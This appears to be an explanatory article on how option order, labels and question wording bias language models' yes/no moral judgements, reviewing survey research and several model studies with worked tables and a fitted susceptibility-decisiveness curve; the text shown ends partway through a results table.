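# Positional bias and confounds in language models' moral judgements, and how activation steering is used to study them

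## What besides moral judgement can decide a model's answer?

People use large language models to screen content, grade work and give advice, and much of that involves judging right and wrong. To learn what moral views a model expresses, researchers usually give it a short dilemma and require an answer in a fixed format, such as "yes" or "no", or the letter of an option. This format makes thousands of answers easy to count, but it also lets factors other than the dilemma decide the answer. One is positional bias, a tendency to choose an option because of its place in the prompt rather than its content. Some researchers study the problem by varying the prompt and comparing the answers, which works with any model. Others use activation steering, which changes a model's internal state while it runs and so requires access to the model's internals.

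In an invented example, a clinic cut off by a flood has five doses of an antidote. The doctor has promised all five to one patient, who will die without them. Five more patients then arrive, and one dose each would save them. The doctor could break the promise and treat the five new patients.

An evaluator could ask whether the model approves of breaking the promise, or whether it opposes it. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) builds pairs of such questions that differ only in the verb, APPROVE or OPPOSE, and include an instruction to answer only with yes or no. Repeating each pair with "no or yes" in the instruction gives four forms. Three very different respondents would answer them as follows:

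| Question about breaking the promise | Order of the options | Rejects breaking the promise | Always picks the word "no" | Always picks the last option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you approve? | yes, no | no | no | no |
| Do you approve? | no, yes | no | no | yes |
| Do you oppose? | yes, no | yes | no | no |
| Do you oppose? | no, yes | yes | no | yes |

The first row uses the form most people would write. All three respondents answer "no" there, even though only one of them has a view about the doctor.

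A confound is a factor that varies together with the one under study, so that either could explain the result. In the first row, the verdict, the word and its position on the page are confounds of one another, because rejecting the doctor's plan means writing "no", and "no" comes last. Changing the question's polarity (whether it asks for approval or opposition) separates the verdict from the answer word, which is the word the model must produce, whatever it means in that question. When the question asks about opposition, for example, "no" sides with breaking the promise. Changing the order of the answers separates the word from its position. Even with both changes, "yes" is still both a word and an affirmative verdict, so detecting a preference for the affirmative verdict itself, which Huang calls verdict attachment, takes other formats, such as questions with A and B as labels.

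Each option can also have a label, such as a letter, number or symbol. If the evaluator writes "A. Keep the promise" above "B. Break the promise", a model biased towards the letter A will appear to favour keeping promises. Swapping the two actions does not show whether the label or the position is responsible, because "Break the promise" then gains both the letter A and the top line. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Selection Biases*, therefore measure the effects of option order and option token (the label) separately.

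### From prompt to answer

A token is the unit in which a model reads and writes text: a whole word, a fragment of one, or a punctuation mark. At the end of the prompt the model computes a logit, which is a score, for every token that could come next. A standard formula, the softmax, turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. The software then takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities. Where only "yes" and "no" have a realistic chance, the formula reduces to

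P("no") = 1 / (1 + e^−(logit of "no" − logit of "yes")),

so only the gap between the two logits matters. A gap of 5 in favour of "no" gives that word a probability of 99.3%. If some feature of the format takes 1 off the gap, the probability slips to 98.2% and nobody notices. Where the gap is zero, the same push moves "no" from 50% to 27%. A format effect of constant strength can thus be invisible on a case the model has all but decided and large on one where it is torn.

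A model computes its logits through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers for every token position, revises it and passes it to the next layer. The list at one layer and one position is called an activation. The number of patients, the verb "oppose" and the order of "yes" and "no" can affect the answer only through the activations, so a researcher who examines them finds the question's format represented along with its moral content. Outsiders can read and change the activations of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but companies that sell access to closed models don't allow this.

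Real models seldom behave like the pure types in the table. Suppose that, format aside, a model would endorse breaking the promise 40% of the time, that the word "no" gains 20 percentage points in either position, and that the last option gains 10. The model then endorses breaking the promise 10% of the time in the first form, 30% in the second, 70% in the third and 50% in the fourth. An evaluator who used only the first form would report that the model rarely endorses breaking promises, while one who used only the third would report that it usually does. The average of the four is 40%, which matches the initial assumption. Asking in every arrangement of a feature equally often, so that its effect cancels in the average, is called counterbalancing. The effects cancel exactly here because each adds or subtracts a fixed amount of probability. Effects that act on the logits cancel only approximately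 when the model leans strongly one way. The average also doesn't show how large the effects were, so an evaluator needs to report the range from 10% to 70% as well.

### Order effects in human surveys

Survey researchers found that the order of options affects people's answers long before language models existed. Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, analysed an experiment in the 1984 General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults. Interviewers showed people a card listing thirteen qualities a child might have and asked which three were the most desirable. Two-thirds of the respondents saw the standard order and one-third saw the reverse. "Has good manners" was chosen by 26.4% of respondents when it was at the top of the card and 10.1% when it was at the bottom. Honesty fell from 65.7% to 48.4% when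 it moved from third on the card to eleventh, but it was the most popular choice in both groups. Qualities near the middle of the card, whose positions barely changed, kept roughly the same support.

People were not assigned to the two cards purely at random, and those who saw the standard order had more education. Krosnick and Alwin argue that this probably made the effect look smaller than it was, since the effect was stronger among respondents with less schooling and smaller vocabularies.

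Options can gain from being listed early, which is called a primacy effect, or late, which is called a recency effect. Krosnick and Alwin's explanation draws on Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, which is settling for an acceptable answer instead of searching for the best one. When options are printed on a card, people pay most attention to the first ones, think of reasons in favour of them, and may stop once they have found enough acceptable ones, so the theory predicts a primacy effect. When an interviewer reads the options aloud, each new option interrupts thought about the one before. The last is the one people have time to consider, so the theory predicts a recency effect.

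The prediction for spoken questions has held up reasonably well. Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007), in *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*, pooled 548 experiments from Gallup telephone surveys in which interviewers read two options in one order to half the respondents and in the reverse order to the rest. The later option gained in most of them, by 2.19 percentage points on average. Significant recency effects appeared in 19.2% of the experiments and significant primacy effects in 1.8%, and the shifts were larger when the question was hard to understand. The average shift is small compared with the sixteen points that "good manners" lost on the long card. An older review, Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, found mixed results for spoken questions. On four simple questions, the first option gained about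 2%, if it gained at all.

Human answers also depend on polarity. Kalton and Schuman report an experiment by Schuman and Presser (1981) with two statements worded as exact opposites. The first was that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and the second was that social conditions are more to blame than individuals. If respondents were consistent, they would agree with the first as often as they disagreed with the second, but 59.6% agreed with the first and 43.2% disagreed with the second. The two statements correspond to the approve and oppose forms of the antidote case.

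Satisficing is a theory about attention and effort, and a model that receives the whole prompt as text may err for different reasons. The experimental design transfers better than the explanation, and it works better on models than on people. A survey researcher has to give different forms to different people, which risks unequal groups, a problem Krosnick and Alwin encountered. An evaluator can give all four forms to the same model, each in a fresh conversation with no memory of the others.

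### What multiple-choice tests revealed

Clear early evidence on how option order affects language models came from exam questions. In *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT, on five sets of questions with three to five options each. They changed only the order of the options. Because they knew the correct answers, they could calculate the lowest and highest accuracy that reordering could produce by picking, for each question, the order that most hurt or most helped the model. The figures below are percentages of correct answers when the models were given no worked examples.

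| Questions (number of options) | GPT-4, original order | GPT-4, lowest to highest | InstructGPT, original order | InstructGPT, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense (5) | 84.3 | 71.7 to 94.6 | 72.3 | 48.3 to 91.4 |
| Logical deduction (3) | 92.3 | 84.2 to 97.3 | 64.0 | 24.6 to 98.7 |
| Abstract algebra (4) | 57.0 | 27.0 to 80.0 | 33.0 | 2.0 to 72.0 |
| High school chemistry (4) | 71.9 | 48.3 to 90.1 | 44.8 | 16.3 to 82.8 |
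| Professional law (4) | 66.1 | 53.4 to 78.2 | 48.6 | 23.7 to 74.3 |

The gap between a model's best and worst cases ranges from 13 to 74 percentage points. It is the share of questions that the model got right in one order and wrong in another. An ordinary shuffle would not produce either extreme. When Pezeshkpour and Hruschka instead took a majority vote over ten random orders, accuracy rose by at most 2 points for GPT-4 and 8 for InstructGPT. Worked examples in the prompt did little to help. GPT-4's gap on chemistry was 44 points with five examples and 42 with none.

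Their explanation is that the model is uncertain between its top two or three options, and positional bias then decides which one it picks. Consistent with this, the range was wider where the models made more errors. One of their example questions, about what most items in shops are even when on sale, also fits, because its options include both "overpriced" and "expensive". They also asked the models whether more than one option could be a highly probable answer, and the models replied "yes" for over 94% of the order-sensitive questions. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they give no matching rate for questions whose answers held steady, and the models may also be biased towards one word when answering a yes/no question.

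The direction of the bias differed between the two models. On five-option questions, GPT-4's preferred answer gained most when it was listed first and its rival last, while InstructGPT's gained most from the reverse order. A correction fitted to one model would therefore have worsened the bias in the other.

Other researchers soon found the same weakness elsewhere. In *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?* (2024), the correct answer always stayed at D, yet swapping the wrong options at A and B changed the models' answers, more so for GPT-3.5-turbo than for GPT-4. *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy* (2024) reports that every model it compared lost accuracy on MMLU, a widely used exam covering many subjects, when the contents of the options were reordered, though by varying amounts. All of those models are now old, and by 2025 newer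 ones seemed to depend less on order, but *The Order Effect* (2025) considered it unclear whether the improvement was enough for practical use. Huang found that several frontier models of 2026 still favoured the first or the last option on moral dilemmas, as part of a wider yes-no bias.

### Why a moral question is harder to check

When the format of an exam question leads a model to a wrong answer, the answer key reveals the mistake and the score drops. In one of Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's examples, reordering the options made GPT-4 switch from "hen house" to "outside of bedroom window", and the key shows which answer was wrong. The antidote case has no answer key. Suppose the model approves of breaking the promise when "yes" comes first and disapproves when "no" does. The evaluator learns that order mattered, but can't tell from the two answers which, if either, reflects the model's view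 of the doctor. An evaluator who asks only once can't even tell that order mattered, because a moral verdict caused by the format looks like any other verdict.

Ties make this worse. A near-tie between two answers to a chemistry question means that the model lacks knowledge or the question is a bad one. A near-tie over the antidote may also arise when the case is well understood and the reasons are evenly balanced. If the format then demands a single word, a small influence from the prompt, such as the order of the options, is enough to decide the answer. An evaluator who records that word as a conviction is making a mistake, and the order effect is no proof of poor moral reasoning. Human surveys give an idea of how much neutrality a forced choice can hide. In one series of experiments that Kalton and Schuman review, an explicit middle option raised the share of neutral answers by between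 15 and 49 per cent.

Neutrality can also look like a bias towards a particular word. A person who neither approves nor opposes could honestly answer "no" to both questions, as would a respondent who always picks "no". Huang's method treats approving and opposing as complements, so that an indifferent respondent answers each question at chance and adds nothing to the measured bias. Huang acknowledges that this is an assumption, and that forced yes/no answers cannot fully distinguish neutrality from inconsistency. Comparisons of printed order do not depend on this assumption, because swapping "yes or no" for "no or yes" does not change the question's meaning. Whatever respondents think of the doctor's promise, even if they are neutral, the swap gives them no reason to change their answer.

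## How much do order and wording change models' moral answers?

Models' moral answers change with the order and wording of the question, often more than people's do. Most studies alter several features of the format together, so it is hard to tell how much of the change comes from order alone.

### "No" to both questions

In the first of four experiments in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 22 problems to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct). Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, counts 13 of these as moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow a medically assisted suicide. The other nine set self-interest against the good of a group, as when a household decides whether to save water in a drought.

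The models were more altruistic than people on the group problems. On the moral dilemmas, they showed a stronger omission bias, a preference for doing nothing over acting. Dolan reports that they showed this bias whether or not the action broke a moral rule.

An omission bias is easy to confuse with a bias towards "no", because "no" means doing nothing when the question is whether to act. Cheung and colleagues therefore reworded the questions in a second experiment, with 474 people. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. Answering "no" keeps the person on the call if the question is whether to leave and help, but sends them to the roommate if the question is whether to stay on the call. A respondent with an omission bias answers "no" to the first question and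 "yes" to the second, while one biased towards "no" answers "no" to both.

*Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, a preprint by Cheung and colleagues, reports both biases. Most of the models leaned towards "no", with GPT-4o the exception. A third experiment, with 491 people, replicated the biases on everyday conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they were in the wrong. According to 404 Media, people's answers differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points between questions about doing something and questions about not doing it, while the differences for the four models ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points.

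The omission bias could be larger still. 404 Media reports that in questions about helping others, both people and models chose to help about half the time when helping required action. When helping meant carrying on as before, people still chose to help about half the time, but the models did so 99.25% of the time on average.

None of the yes-no figures can be attributed to position. As with the antidote questions, a model that answers "no" twice may be biased towards the word "no", the negative verdict or, if the prompt always names "yes" first, the last option.

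In their fourth experiment, Cheung and colleagues looked for the origin of the biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1. The chat version showed both biases. Neither appeared in the pretrained version, which had no chat training, or in Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Centaur's result suggests that the biases come from the kind of fine-tuning that produces a chatbot, not from fine-tuning in general. But the comparison covers only one family of models, and it can't identify which part of chat training is responsible because that training changes many things at once. The pretrained version's lack of bias is also informative only if its answers depended on the dilemmas, since a model that answered at random would show neither bias. Cheung and colleagues say only that the biases "likely arise" from fine-tuning for chatbots.

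### Swapping labels and scenarios

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, tested order and labels more directly. They re-examined a study by Takemoto, who had given language models dilemmas from the Moral Machine. In this experiment, a self-driving car's brakes fail and the respondent chooses whom it should spare. Each prompt describes two outcomes, labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2", and asks for the better one in a single word. The outcomes differ in features such as the number, age, gender and fitness of the people at risk, or whether the car spares people or pets. Researchers can use thousands of these choices to estimate how much each feature affects a model's answers.

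Oh and Demberg first reproduced Takemoto's result for Llama 2 7B, a small open-weight model, on 50,000 scenarios. When they replaced the labels with "(A)" and "(B)", almost all of the model's apparent preferences reversed. With the new labels, it almost always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer, and a model that always chooses the same label should show no preferences.

In the scenarios generated by Takemoto's program, the option that spared the larger group appeared 6,256 times as Case 1 and 2,086 times as Case 2. A model that always chose Case 1 would therefore spare the larger group 75% of the time, and one that always chose Case 2 would do so 25% of the time, even though neither considered group size. The scenarios had similar imbalances for species, age, gender, fitness and social status. The models' apparent moral values, and the later reversal of those values, could therefore come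 from how the program distributed outcomes between the two cases.

After balancing the scenarios, Oh and Demberg still found models that favoured one case. One version of OLMo, an open model, chose Case 2 in 99.04% of prompts. GPT-4 chose Case 2 in 59.38% and Case 1 in 32.77%. Content can't explain these gaps once it is balanced, but "Case 2" is both a label and a place in the prompt. To separate the two, Oh and Demberg moved the labels and the scenarios in turn. With X and Y standing for the two scenarios, respondents who ignore the content would choose as follows:

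| Arrangement | First option | Second option | Always picks the first option | Always picks "Case 1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Case 1: X | Case 2: Y | X | X |
| Labels swapped | Case 2: X | Case 1: Y | X | Y |
| Scenarios swapped | Case 1: Y | Case 2: X | Y | Y |

A model may favour a scenario because of its position or because it is labelled "Case 1". Swapping the scenarios while leaving the labels in place can reveal either bias, but not which of the two is present. If only the labels are swapped, the test detects a bias towards "Case 1" but misses one based purely on position.

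Oh and Demberg also tried changes unrelated to order. They tested all of these changes on four open-weight models and counted how often a valid answer switched to the other scenario. The figures are percentages, and every row except the last compares the changed prompt with the original.

| Change to the prompt | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels swapped | 65.02 | 10.01 | 38.78 | 36.73 |
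| Scenarios swapped | 51.70 | 78.19 | 43.05 | 19.29 |
| "(A)" and "(B)" as labels | 53.19 | 38.33 | 36.39 | 19.80 |
| Double bars between parts of the prompt | 25.39 | 11.50 | 28.17 | 10.89 |
| "Can you respond with one word only?" | 68.98 | 8.75 | 30.16 | 11.25 |
| "Better for you" instead of "for autonomous driving" | 14.45 | 10.72 | 36.00 | 13.90 |
| "Never ever start your response with 'I'" | 87.19 | 6.17 | 34.10 | 11.68 |
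| Same answer in all 16 versions | 0 | 0.01 | 1.28 | 12.61 |

Random guessing between two options would change about 50% of answers from one prompt to the other. Llama 2 7B changed 87% of its answers, which means it had one bias under the original prompt and a different one under the new prompt.

Mistral 7B kept its choice 90% of the time when only the labels moved, and changed it 78% of the time when the scenarios moved. These figures fit a preference for a position better than the preference for a particular label that Oh and Demberg infer. They expect a model that follows the content to score 0% in every row of their table, so a change must mean choosing the other scenario. A model that preferred a label would have switched scenarios when the labels moved.

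Llama 3.1 70B has the opposite pattern, with more answers changing when the labels are swapped than when the scenarios are. Its position and label biases may oppose each other. Suppose that coming first adds 1 to an option's logit and the label "Case 1" subtracts 1. The two effects cancel in the usual layout, and they still cancel when the scenarios trade places. When the labels trade places, the first option's logit is 1 higher and the second's is 1 lower, a gap of 2. Another possible reason is that the model performs poorly on lists numbered backwards. An evaluator who reversed the options in the ordinary way, with each scenario taking the label of its new place, would have found only about half as many changed answers as the label swap produced.

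Some of the changes are due to chance. Oh and Demberg sampled each answer according to the model's probabilities, so the same prompt could produce a different answer the second time, and they don't report how often repeating a prompt changed the answer. The double bars changed 10.89% of the 70B model's answers, which is a rough upper limit on the share that chance is likely to explain. Swapping the scenarios changed 19.29%, so the swap has a real effect, but chance accounts for part of that figure.

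Brucks and Toubia separated order from labels more completely, on a task without moral content. They asked GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 to judge similarity, and tested every combination of option order, option labels, question framing and whether the model had to justify its answer. Because the labels varied independently of position, this design can attribute an effect to position. The models favoured certain positions and certain labels, and the framing and the request for a justification affected both biases. Columbia Business School's (2025) summary of the work reports that ChatGPT consistently favoured the first option, and that combining the answers to several differently worded prompts cancelled the bias. These similarity judgements can't show how large the effect would be on a moral dilemma.

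### When a changed answer is not a mistake

A model that changes its answer is inconsistent only if both versions of the question should get the same answer. Changing the order, labels or punctuation clearly leaves the right answer the same. Oh and Demberg's switch from "better for autonomous driving" to "better for you" may change it, because a good rule for traffic can differ from what a respondent would prefer. Replacing "may" with "must" also changes the question, since someone can hold that the doctor with the antidote may break the promise but deny that the doctor must.

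Many people believe that causing harm is worse than allowing it, and the models that Cheung and colleagues found to prefer inaction could be expressing that belief more strongly than most people do. The belief is open to objection, but it isn't contradictory. The yes-no bias they also found is harder to defend, because staying in the meeting and not leaving it are the same act. Still, the two wordings aren't quite neutral, since "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?" draws attention to neglect and "Do you leave the meeting to go and help?" does not. Huang's approve and oppose pairs leave less room for such differences in emphasis.

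Other changes give a respondent a reason to reconsider. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) tested changes such as turning anonymous hostages into "your family". Nearly all of the models became more willing to break a moral rule, and so did people. An evaluator who counted that as fragility would penalise models for responding to something that many people think matters.

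### Do the models have settled views?

Oh and Demberg conclude that the models lack the capability for moral reasoning in dilemmas. They argue that a model that consistently preferred some values to others would not change its choice because of small formatting differences. To test whether the task was simply too confusing, they also had the models choose between killing the characters and sparing them. The models were highly accurate across the different prompts. They could evidently follow the instructions, so Oh and Demberg attribute the failure to difficulty weighing one value against another.

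The same results would appear if the models had views but were close to a tie on many of the dilemmas, where the format matters most. The choice between killing and sparing is not close. Oh and Demberg's breakdown by feature gives this reply some support. For each feature, they took about a thousand pairs of scenarios that differed only in that feature and counted how often a model failed to give the same answer to three prompts: the original, a changed version with "Case" labels, and the same change with "(A)" and "(B)". Three coin tosses would fail to match 75% of the time. When the change swapped the scenarios, Llama 3.1 70B's answers failed to match in 4.29% of choices between people and pets, 16.20% of choices between larger and smaller groups, and 76.39% of choices between men and women. If a model treats gender as irrelevant, it has no good basis for choosing between men and women,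 so guessing is reasonable when the format requires an answer.

Near-ties don't explain all of the inconsistency. When the labels were swapped, the same model's answers failed to match in 54.01% of choices between people and pets and 72.96% of choices about group size. The options in these questions seem far from tied, so if the model has a view on them, this format hid it.

A model can have real knowledge of a subject and still give unstable answers to exam questions about it. When Pezeshkpour and Hruschka put the answer options for every chemistry question in the worst order for GPT-4, it still got almost half of the questions right, so it knew some chemistry even though its answers to many of the others were unstable. Moral answers may well be a similar mixture of settled and unsettled cases.

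People are not fully consistent either. Cheung and colleagues found a small gap of 4.6 points, but the two statements about crime in Schuman and Presser's survey produced a gap of 16.4 points, which would fall inside the range for the four models. The measures are not identical, so this shows only that human answers can also depend heavily on wording. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) ask in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* whether human annotators react to changed prompts as models do and, if so, whether the models' brittleness should count as a problem.

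Giving models and people identical prompts makes a comparison between them fair in one sense, but if the format affects the two groups differently, it can create a difference in their answers that has nothing to do with morality. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) gave ChatGPT and Sonnet exactly the wording, options and rating scale that people had seen, and included supplementary checks for position and label biases.

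Averaging over formats can't by itself establish that a model has a view. If each option comes first in half the prompts, a model that always picks the first option will choose each one half the time, and so will a model that finds the case evenly balanced. Better evidence of a view is an average that changes with the content of the dilemma, and agreement between very different ways of asking. Studies differ on how much agreement they find. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) reports that structured protocols for asking agreed on 67.6% of judgements, and that all three protocols matched in only 35.7% of cases. Each protocol combines several choices about how to ask, so these figures measure instability in general and not positional bias. Huang reports closer agreement on newer models between numerical ratings and free-text decisions.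 The models, dilemmas and measures all differ, so both results can be right.

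## Does a small order effect mean a stable judgement?

A small order effect can mean that the order of the options has little influence on a model. It can also mean that the evaluator picked dilemmas where the model strongly prefers one option, so the effect barely shows. For example, if the patient in the antidote case had only a headache, an evaluator would find almost no order effect, even in a model that follows the order whenever it has no clear preference.

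Huang found this pattern in Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched off. When the model had a clear view on a dilemma, changing which answer word endorsed an action made little difference to its judgement. The change made a large difference when the model was nearly undecided, and the shift was always towards "no".

### Susceptibility and decisiveness

Huang describes the pattern with a curve that has two parameters. For a flip pair, which is two forms of a question that pose the same decision and differ in one feature of the format, the curve is

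p± = σ((θ ± m) / s).

Here p is the probability that the model endorses breaking a moral rule for the greater good. The plus sign applies to the form in which the feature favours breaking the rule, for example because "yes" endorses it, and the minus sign to the other form. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns the gap between two logits into a probability.

- **θ is the model's stance**, from −1 (firmly against breaking the rule) to +1 (firmly in favour). Huang estimates it from numerical ratings, so it does not depend on yes/no answers.
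- **m is susceptibility**, the distance that the feature moves the model along the stance scale. If m is 0.2, the feature has the same effect as a stance 0.2 more favourable. A negative m means a pull the other way, such as towards "no".
- **s is decisiveness**, the width of the zone in which the model's answers change from almost always "against" to almost always "in favour". A smaller s means a more decisive model.

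The pull of the feature is the difference between the two probabilities. With m fixed at 0.2, it can be large or negligible:

| Stance θ | Decisiveness s | Endorses when the feature favours it | Endorses when the feature opposes it | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 88.1% | 11.9% | 0.76 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 99.995% | 99.75% | 0.002 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 55.5% | 44.5% | 0.11 |

With a stance of 0.8, both probabilities are so close to 100% that the feature can barely change them, which is called saturation. In the last row, the model has no clear preference, but its answers depend only weakly on its stance, so a shift of 0.2 changes them little.

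The average pull therefore depends on which dilemmas the evaluator chose. For the same model with the same susceptibility, it would be 0.38 if half the dilemmas resembled the first row and half the second, but 0.002 if all of them resembled the second.

Averages are still informative when models face the same dilemmas. Across Huang's 23 configurations, each of which is one model at one reasoning setting, ranking by m gives almost the same order as ranking by average pull, with a rank correlation of 0.98 for both word and position. The two rankings differ where models differ in decisiveness.

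### Three meanings of a near-zero result

Three of Huang's configurations show almost no yes-no bias on average, for different reasons. The table gives their results for the answer word. The last column shows the expected pull on a perfectly balanced dilemma, calculated by setting θ to zero in each fitted curve. Each range follows from Huang's 95% interval for m/s.

| Configuration | Average word pull | Dilemmas near a tie | s | Implied pull at a tie |
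|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, no reasoning | +0.01 | 17 of 18 | 0.30 | −0.05 (−0.22 to +0.11) |
| Gemini 3 Flash, high reasoning | −0.06 | 3 of 18 | 0.05 | −0.53 (−0.63 to 0.00) |
| Opus 5, maximum reasoning | −0.06 | 7 of 18 | 0.03 | −0.34 (−0.94 to +0.07) |

Huang calls GPT-5.4-mini genuinely robust. Almost every dilemma was close to a tie for the model, so a strong word bias would have had many chances to appear. In the supplement, Huang more cautiously calls the result a non-detection. The interval for m runs from −0.12 to +0.09, which does not rule out a susceptibility like that of Sonnet 4.6 (−0.11), which has a clear word bias. The result also covers only word and position, and the same configuration has a verdict attachment of +0.22.

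Gemini 3 Flash answered most of the dilemmas decisively, which hid its biases. The fit shows a pull towards "no" and a pull towards the first option, both large relative to the narrow range in which the model is undecided. When "yes" is printed first, the two pulls partly cancel, which makes the biases even harder to see in the usual yes-no comparison. But the estimate rests mainly on three dilemmas, and the interval for the pull towards "no" reaches zero.

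The question is unresolved for Opus 5. Its answers switch so abruptly that only dilemmas very close to a tie reveal anything about its susceptibility to order. The data are compatible both with order having almost no effect at a tie and with it deciding nearly every answer there. Opus 5 has the same average order effect as Gemini, so the average alone could not have distinguished the two models.

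### Why decisiveness is not temperature

A language model's temperature setting also affects how much its answers vary. The software divides the logits by the temperature before converting them to probabilities, so a higher temperature brings the options' probabilities closer together. Huang ran every model at a temperature of 1, yet s ranged from 0.03 to 0.95.

Decisiveness is how strongly the model's stance affects the gap between the logits of its possible answers. Temperature then determines how that gap becomes a sampled answer. Raising the temperature would increase the fitted s, but differences in s between models at the same temperature must have another cause.

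Huang checked this on two open-weight models whose logits are available, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B. Comparing the logits with the sampled answers gave effective temperatures of 0.90 and 1.00, close to the setting of 1. The fitted values of s were much lower (0.27 and 0.30) and roughly halved when the models reasoned first. Because the check covered only these two models, it supports the same conclusion about the closed models only indirectly.

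### How far to trust the fit

The fit assumes that one curve, with one m and one s, describes all of a model's dilemmas. If the model is more biased toward the word "no" in stories about killing than in stories about taxes, the curve won't show the difference. The fit also assumes that a feature shifts the model equally far in both directions, and that a model with a stance of zero would split its yes/no answers evenly if the format had no effect.

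Huang collected 1.35 million answers, but the main analysis has at most 18 dilemmas per configuration, and the few near a tie largely determine m and s. The 18 dilemmas come from only 12 stories, several of which appear in more than one version, such as one about acting and one about failing to act. Huang treats these versions as separate cases when calculating intervals, so the intervals may be too narrow. Of the 23 fits for the answer word, 11 carry a warning, usually because too many answers were saturated.

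Huang also tested whether the fit could predict results on ten new dilemmas, using Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 without reasoning. Huang measured the model's stance on each dilemma and fixed the predictions before decoding any of the new yes/no answers.

| Feature | Average on the original dilemmas | Prediction from the fit | Result on the new dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer word | −0.40 | −0.44 | −0.49 |
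| Position | −0.33 | −0.37 | −0.32 |

The predicted averages were close, but reusing the old average would have worked better for position. Predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 for word and 0.39 for position, so errors on single cases partly cancelled in the average. The test was also mild, because all ten new dilemmas were near a tie for Haiku, as were 17 of the original 18. It therefore could not show whether the fit stays accurate when an evaluator moves from hard cases to easy ones.

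### What reasoning changes

Many recent models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. In Huang's experiments, this reasoning reduced some format effects, left others in place and occasionally added one. The largest reductions were in models with strong biases. The overall yes-no bias runs from −1 for a model that always answers "no" to +1 for one that always answers "yes", whether the question asks about approving or opposing. With "yes" printed first, it shrank from −0.91 to −0.22 in Sonnet 4.5 and from −0.32 to −0.04 in Opus 5. GPT-5.4-mini had almost no bias without reasoning (+0.01), but favoured "yes" by 0.19 at low reasoning effort and 0.11 at high effort.

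Reasoning can change a model's position pull without changing its word pull. In Sonnet 4.6, position pull shrank from −0.13 with no reasoning to −0.02 with maximum reasoning, while word pull stayed at about −0.15. Reasoning may not explain all of the change in position pull, because Huang collected the maximum-reasoning answers about two weeks after the others. A related measure of order bias in the same model, without reasoning, roughly halved over seven weeks, although the model's identifier never changed.

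A smaller average effect can also come from greater decisiveness. When Haiku 4.5 reasoned, its word susceptibility fell from 0.42 to 0.17, but s fell almost in proportion, from 0.38 to 0.14. Reasoning therefore narrowed the range of dilemmas on which the word mattered without reducing the fitted pull on a perfectly balanced dilemma, which stayed at about 0.5 in favour of "no".

The usual yes-no comparison can miss an improvement. In OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, the yes-no bias stayed between −0.07 and −0.09 at all three reasoning settings, while verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.32 and then +0.22. However, verdict attachment is measured on questions with A and B as labels, and at high effort Luna produced no reasoning on only 21% of those, compared with 62% of the yes/no questions. The yes-no bias may have stayed flat partly because Luna often answered the yes/no questions without reasoning.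 Luna's verdict attachment also depends on the verbs "approve" and "oppose". When Huang reworded the whole question instead, the figure without reasoning was +0.13, and its interval included zero.

Models often generate no reasoning when asked for it. At low effort, Sonnet 4.6 generated no reasoning tokens on 96.5% of calls, Sonnet 5 on 99.1% and Luna on 60.5%. When Huang gave Sonnet 4.6 a budget of 8,000 reasoning tokens, it typically used seven, compared with 656 at the maximum setting. Comparing "low reasoning" with "no reasoning" in these Sonnet models would therefore mostly have meant comparing responses generated without reasoning in both conditions.

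### Balanced scores that hide uneven responses

A model can also appear neutral between two groups but be easier to push towards one than the other. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking models which of two groups to save from death. The groups differed in gender, age, wealth, handedness or nationality, and each contained one to ten people. The models answered without a cue, with a cue favouring one group, and with a matching cue favouring the other. Most cues were a single sentence, such as a claim that people in a survey preferred saving one group, but one type gave three examples in which the smaller group was chosen.

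The study covered DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.2, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B, each with and without reasoning. Each model received each comparison eight times, four times in each order, so that order effects would largely cancel. Blandfort and colleagues applied the same method to BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, and DailyDilemmas, a set of everyday moral choices. In the table, a condition is one combination of model, topic and type of cue.

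| Measure | Saving groups | BBQ | DailyDilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift after a cue (percentage points) | 15.0 | 17.7 | 12.3 |
| Average shift when repeating prompts without a cue (percentage points) | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Neutral conditions with uneven responses to the two cues | 44.4% | 39.3% | 8.8% |
| The same, after correcting for many tests | 43.0% | 28.6% | 3.4% |
| Significant effects that went against the cue | 17.7% | 10.5% | 0.2% |

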